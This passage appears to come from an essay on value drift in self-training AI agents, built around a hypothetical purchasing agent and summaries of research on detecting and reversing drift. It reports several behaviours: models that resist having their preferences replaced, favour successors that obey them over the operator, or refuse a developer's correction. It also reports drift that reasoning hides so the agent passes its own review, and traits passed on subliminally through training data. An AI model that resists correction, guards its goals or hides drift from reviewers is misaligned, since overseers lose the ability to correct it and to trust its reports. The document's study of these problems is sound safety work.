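B could instead ask itself what it values now. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan rejects this method because the weights that may have drifted also produce the model's description of itself. The argument seems too strong, since the models in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* described themselves as more harmful after harmful training. But self-reports can lag behind a newly learned value, and many are too general to be much use, because a description that fits almost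 any AI model will probably stay the same when one model's values change. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24).

Thinking carefully may not help either. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then asked the model whether it would take more resources, access or freedom than its work required. The table shows how much less often each version declined than a version trained only on correct answers, in percentage points:

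| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Without reasoning | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

At 75%, the model with reasoning looked the same as the one trained on correct advice, but its activations along a direction associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to those of the model trained only on harmful answers. So the training had changed a disposition, and reasoning kept most of the change out of the answers. In a further test at 75%, about 200 words of reasoning, often cut off before the end, removed roughly four-fifths of the difference.

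The reasoning was about as unselfish as the answers that followed, so it did not seem to hide selfish aims. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Alternatively, reasoning may bring the model's earlier safety training back into effect. Either way, an agent like this could pass its own review. It would reason about each test question, answer well and conclude that nothing had changed, then act on the new disposition whenever it answered without reasoning. Kaplan tested this in only one small reasoning model, and when nearly all the training answers were harmful, the change also appeared when the model reasoned.

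Removing the stated value is a more revealing check. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel says that a system "possesses" a goal if its memories and habits would rebuild the goal and make it effective again after someone deleted the sentence expressing it. He thinks most present-day AI systems would simply lose the goal. B could hide its note for a month and see what it pays. If the figure falls back to $300, B had been following the note all along, and the retraining had not worked or had worn off.

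### A judge that need not name the value

An agent that trains on its own output can drift in its values without learning anything new about the world. In a common setup, a model writes several answers, a judge picks the best ones, and the model trains on those before it writes the next batch. Value dynamics is the study of how values change in such loops.

In July 2026, a researcher followed two values through loops of this kind. The models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, had first learned either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt and a judge kept the two it preferred. The model trained on the kept answers, and the researcher then measured the value again on other prompts. The next value turned out to be roughly

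next value ≈ pool mean + spread × agreement

The pool is the set of six answers, each with a score for the value, such as 1 for choosing the gamble and 0 for refusing it. The spread is the standard deviation of these scores, and the agreement is the correlation between the scores and the judge's preferences. Suppose three of the six answers choose the gamble. The mean and the spread are then both 0.5. A judge that always prefers the gamble has an agreement of 1 and keeps two risky answers. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If all six answers choose the gamble, the spread is zero, and the judge's selection can't change the mean.

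Over many prompts, the figures are less extreme. With a mean of 0.5, a spread of 0.2 and an agreement of 0.6, the next value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62. If the spread and agreement stayed the same, two more rounds would bring it to 0.86. In practice, the value in the loops moved mostly in the first rounds and then levelled off.

The rule resembles one that breeders use. A farmer who breeds only her best layers can predict how well the next generation will lay from how much the hens vary and how strictly she selects. The formula here needs no separate term for strictness because, if the judge's preferences follow a normal curve, the best two of six answers average about one standard deviation above the mean. Keeping only the best answer would move the value about a third faster.

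The judge can change a value without knowing about it, because the judge's choices only need to correlate with that value. If the farmer keeps her calmest hens, and calm hens lay smaller eggs, her eggs will get smaller even if she never looks at them. Suppose B trains on the purchases that a reviewer finds best explained. "It is four decibels quieter" is a neater explanation than "I liked the door", so the reviewer will tend to pick purchases that B made because the product was quiet. B will come to care more about noise, even if the reviewer has no opinion about noise and would deny having influenced B.

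The forecasts were good for such a simple rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average value of the kept answers predicted the next measurement with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The advantage was much larger over a whole run, where the rule used only first-round measurements to predict the final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431. The product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the pool.

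Most of the remaining error came from changes in the agreement between the judge's preferences and the value. This agreement depends on which answers the judge is comparing, and each round of training changes those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, these changes made the value rise in some runs and fall in others. A forecast that assumes the agreement stays at its initial level can't predict which way such a run will go.

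The formula also suggests how to stop or reverse drift. Adding answers from the original model to a pool that had become uniform let the judge move the value again. Replacing the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer reversed a run in which the value had risen nearly to its maximum. The researcher tried each method only once, the models had only 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the loops were short. For insecure code, the researcher scored the model's answers to three questions about its coding habits, so that part measured a stated value, not the code the model would write.

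### Selection that leaves no trace in the examples

Reading the training examples would not reliably reveal such drift or other side effects of training. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the experimenters started with 740,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. They used a small model to score each pair by how much an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, would strengthen the model's preference for the better answer, then selected 25,000 pairs based on these scores. When they deliberately selected for sycophancy, the chosen pairs looked unrelated to it, yet every model trained on them became more sycophantic than one trained on a random selection.

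The paper also offers a partial remedy, a method called SALVE that recovers instructions reflecting the hidden trait. These instructions often name the trait explicitly, but they can also include quirks of the model that writes them, such as switching into Chinese. This kind of tool could give an agent a description of what its training data would teach it.

A model can also pass on its preferences through faithful paraphrases. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) reports that models trained on paraphrases written by a dolphin-loving model came to favour dolphins too. Their preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when the text contradicted the preference. Strict checks that each paraphrase kept the original meaning did not prevent this. The evidence is for copies of the same model, which is the relevant case for an agent that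 trains on its own writing.

### Restoring the description but not the memory

An agent that discovers it has changed may try to change back by restoring its old self-description. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description said it was careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, then exposed the agent to users who rewarded speed and confidence. The agent could store what it learned from them in lasting memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place.

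Another model scored the agent's decisiveness on five tasks, such as whether to approve a supplier's contract. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memory, and 5.4 after the old description came back. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

Tallam found that the score for how well the agent's answers fitted its own description had fallen from 7.0 to 3.6. The agent would have seemed fully restored if Tallam had looked only at the description.

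The experiment covered only five tasks and one family of models, so it provides little evidence. Changing the score on one task by one point would move the average by 0.2 and the ratio by 0.04, and the judge came from the same family as the agent. It is also unclear whether a value survived. The agent's weights stayed the same throughout, and its memory recorded that users liked fast and confident answers. It may have been trying to please them, in which case it was following a second set of notes that nobody had restored.

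Tallam ran a second test on two small models from different companies, with ten tasks and no judge. It measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the model's initial answer. After the old description came back, the average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. The memory was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, which had nothing to do with being decisive. Adding any 50 short answers to a model's input might change its replies by that much. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't separate the two explanations, and plans a larger one that compares the memory with irrelevant text of the same length.

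The practical point survives these doubts, because an agent's behaviour can depend on things its self-description leaves out. Tallam proposes a rough score for how much oversight each part of an agent needs:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. Tallam's figures give 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.02, for a self-description. They give 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.6, or about 0.61, for memory, and 0.90 for weights. Tallam says the inputs are guesses, but they show why the self-description, which changes most often, may need the least watching, since anyone can read it and change it back.

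### Identifying with one's preferences

An agent might try to prevent drift by refusing any change to its values, whatever they are. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho gave models a view of themselves that seems to call for this de dicto preservation. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short exchanges in which the model identified itself with its stable preferences, whatever these were and however it had acquired them. According to the exchanges, changing these preferences would produce a different individual. The exchanges contained no wishes and no instruction to resist anything. Other copies of the models learned to identify with their weights, their running process, their model family or their goal.

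Hao and Ho then asked each model to imagine that it checked records for a company and that someone proposed replacing its preferences with a different set. They told the model only that both sets met the company's requirements, not what either contained. Models that identified with their preferences rejected the proposal 91% of the time, compared with an average of 67% for models with other self-concepts.

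Hao and Ho describe the 24 points as a rise over the untrained models, but their figures for individual models don't support this. The untrained models already rejected the proposal about 97% of the time on average, although one of them usually declined to answer. Compared with them, models that learned to identify with preferences were no more protective of those preferences, and models that learned to identify with something else were less protective. Those that identified with their model family rejected the proposal only 41% of the time. The models may protect unknown preferences by default, at least when asked in this way.

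The training had clearer effects on how models would treat copies and successors. In one scenario, the model would shut down and another system would take over its work. Models that identified with their preferences accepted this 84% of the time when the replacement was identical to them, but 13% of the time when it was unrelated. Untrained models accepted it 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

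In another scenario, the model was building a more capable successor and could decide how the successor would think of itself:

| The successor would be | Untrained models | Models that identify with their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A continuation of the model | 4% | 43% |
| Separate, and obey the model before the operator | 0% | 17% |
| Separate, and take instructions from the operator | 96% | 41% |

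When these models could choose which self-concept to emphasize in a successor's training, 67% of their answers favoured their own. Untrained models favoured that self-concept about 4% of the time.

In a last scenario, models chose whether their successor should have their present preferences or different ones. Models that identified with their preferences kept the present ones in 96% of answers, but untrained models did so in 98%. Some models also made this choice for the successor of an unrelated system. The version of gpt-oss that identified with its preferences kept the unrelated system's preferences 90% of the time, about as often as it kept its own. So part of what looks like self-preservation may be a general reluctance to replace preferences that somebody has already approved.

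All of these are multiple-choice answers to hypothetical situations. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. In other research, models have acted to keep their existing preferences during training.

### Protecting whatever is there

Even an agent that acted on such answers might not prevent drift. Suppose that ordinary learning raises what B pays for quiet by $10 each month, starting from $300 in January, and that B firmly protects "my values, whatever they are". In January the phrase refers to values that lead B to pay $300, and by December to values that lead it to pay $410. B's values will have drifted even though it rejected every proposal to change them, because nobody proposed the drift and B never noticed it.

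De dicto preservation can therefore make drift harder to correct. If a developer offers in December to restore the $300, B will see this as an attempt to replace its preferences and refuse. The self-concept that Hao and Ho trained would have the same effect, since it attaches to whatever preferences the model has at the time. It would also stop B from deliberately revising its own values, unless B exempted changes it had chosen.

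Some writers expect a capable model to guard its goals by performing well in training, so that training changes them less. *The goal-guarding hypothesis* examines the claim that the model would want the surviving goals to be promoted. But if the model can't read its goals, it can't check that the surviving ones are those it meant to protect. Each round of training could change its goals slightly and leave it just as determined to protect the new ones.

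To protect its January values in particular, B needs something that hasn't changed since then, such as a saved copy of itself. "Whatever they are" would then refer to the values in that copy, and B could find out in December that its values had changed.

Goertzel has a different proposal, which is to build agents whose values grow back. In his theory, the agent's ordinary thinking keeps pulling it towards a value after damage or a badly chosen change. Whether it drifts far depends on whether the repairs keep up. In a simple version, each month's learning adds $10 to B's distance from its original value, and repair then removes a fifth of the total. The distance approaches a limit where the two balance:

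(distance + 10) × 0.8 = distance, so distance = $40

Without repair, the distance grows by $10 a month for as long as B keeps learning. A rule requiring review of each deliberate change would not stop this, because it does not cover the gradual changes that come from learning. Goertzel also argues that a value that can regrow still needs such a rule, because a single approved change could be too large to recover from.

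Goertzel has worked out the mathematics and says the experiments have yet to be done. The repairs also need a target. If B rebuilds its liking for quiet from memories of its purchases, and the recent ones reflect the drift, it will rebuild the drifted value. A value that grows back after damage may also grow back after B has decided to change it, much as Benson-Tilsen thinks the habits of a friendship can revive the caring.

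An agent may not want to stop all drift in its values. At 18, Goertzel thought he would never have children, because they would distract him from research. He now has five and still does research. A saved copy of him at 18 could have pointed out the change, but it would have been a poor judge of whether to reverse it.

### Behavioural tests

The most direct safeguard is for B to keep testing what it would give up for each of its values. The tests should cover the ways B actually makes choices, so it should take some without its notes and some without time to reason. It should also record the results for different values separately. In a preliminary trial, Kaplan combined seven kinds of behaviour into one score, which fell by only 2.6 points after harmful training, well within the noise, even though the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

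B also needs to know how small a change its tests can detect. Kaplan tests the same model twice, which should show no difference, and uses the variation between the results to estimate the noise. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is then

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

A test can reliably detect only changes that are large compared with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about 3 points in Qwen when it reasoned and roughly 6.5 to 11 points in the other cases. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A finding of no drift therefore means little unless B also states how much drift the test could have missed.

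Another mistake is to use the same test to choose a version and to judge it. Suppose B trains ten copies of itself, all of which make the intended choice 80% of the time, and tests each on 100 choices. By luck alone, the best will score about 86%. If B adopts that copy and reports its score, B will believe it has improved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines this problem and tests the remedy of setting aside some questions for use only on the first and last versions. Because those questions play no part in choosing between versions, B can't select a version for its lucky results on them.

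### Saved copies

If B compares each version only with the one before, it may miss a series of small changes. Ten updates that each shift its answers by 2 points would all pass a test that detects changes of 3 points or more, although together they amount to 20. Comparing every version with the original avoids this.

To help find the cause, B could also train one copy with the doubtful examples and another on the same number of harmless ones, then compare the two. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice alone shifted the internal reading for power-seeking without making the model behave more selfishly. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift from adding harmful answers. Someone who compared the harmful version only with the original would have attributed too much of the total shift to the harmful answers.

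B can also use a saved copy to undo a change, if the copy includes everything B's choices depend on. Restoring the weights but not the notes and memory would repeat the mistake in Tallam's experiment. If B has deliberately revised a value, it should be careful about letting the old copy write or reword its later training texts, because text on any subject may pass on a preference. It would be safer to run tests on the old copy.

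### Outside review

An outside reviewer can test B in situations B would not think of, keep the tests secret and protect the saved copy. Kaplan argues that the reviewer need not be more capable than the agent, because any bias that affects the old and new versions equally cancels out in the comparison. This holds if the reviewer is always 5 points too harsh. But if it overlooks a fifth of selfish answers, a real rise of 10 points in such answers will look like 8, and if it can't recognize a kind of selfishness, it will see no change in that kind.

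The agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. The model drifted no less on the self-interest questions that looked most like tests than on the others, but Kaplan did not study a model that hides drift on purpose. Questions drawn from real use would be harder to recognize as tests, and readings of the model's activations don't rely on its answers.

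Reviewers would ideally spot a problem before training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to predict how training data would change a model's values, partly from the activations the data produced. The predictions correlated with the actual changes, but the overall results were inconclusive. For now, checking a model after training seems more reliable.

Outside review can also cause drift. If B trains on the answers its reviewers approve, the training will shift any of B's values that correlate with the reviewers' tastes. Reviewers who like modest, well-hedged answers could make B more timid about buying anything, even if they never mention purchases. Detecting this would require tests whose results never enter B's training, and someone other than the reviewers to look at the results.
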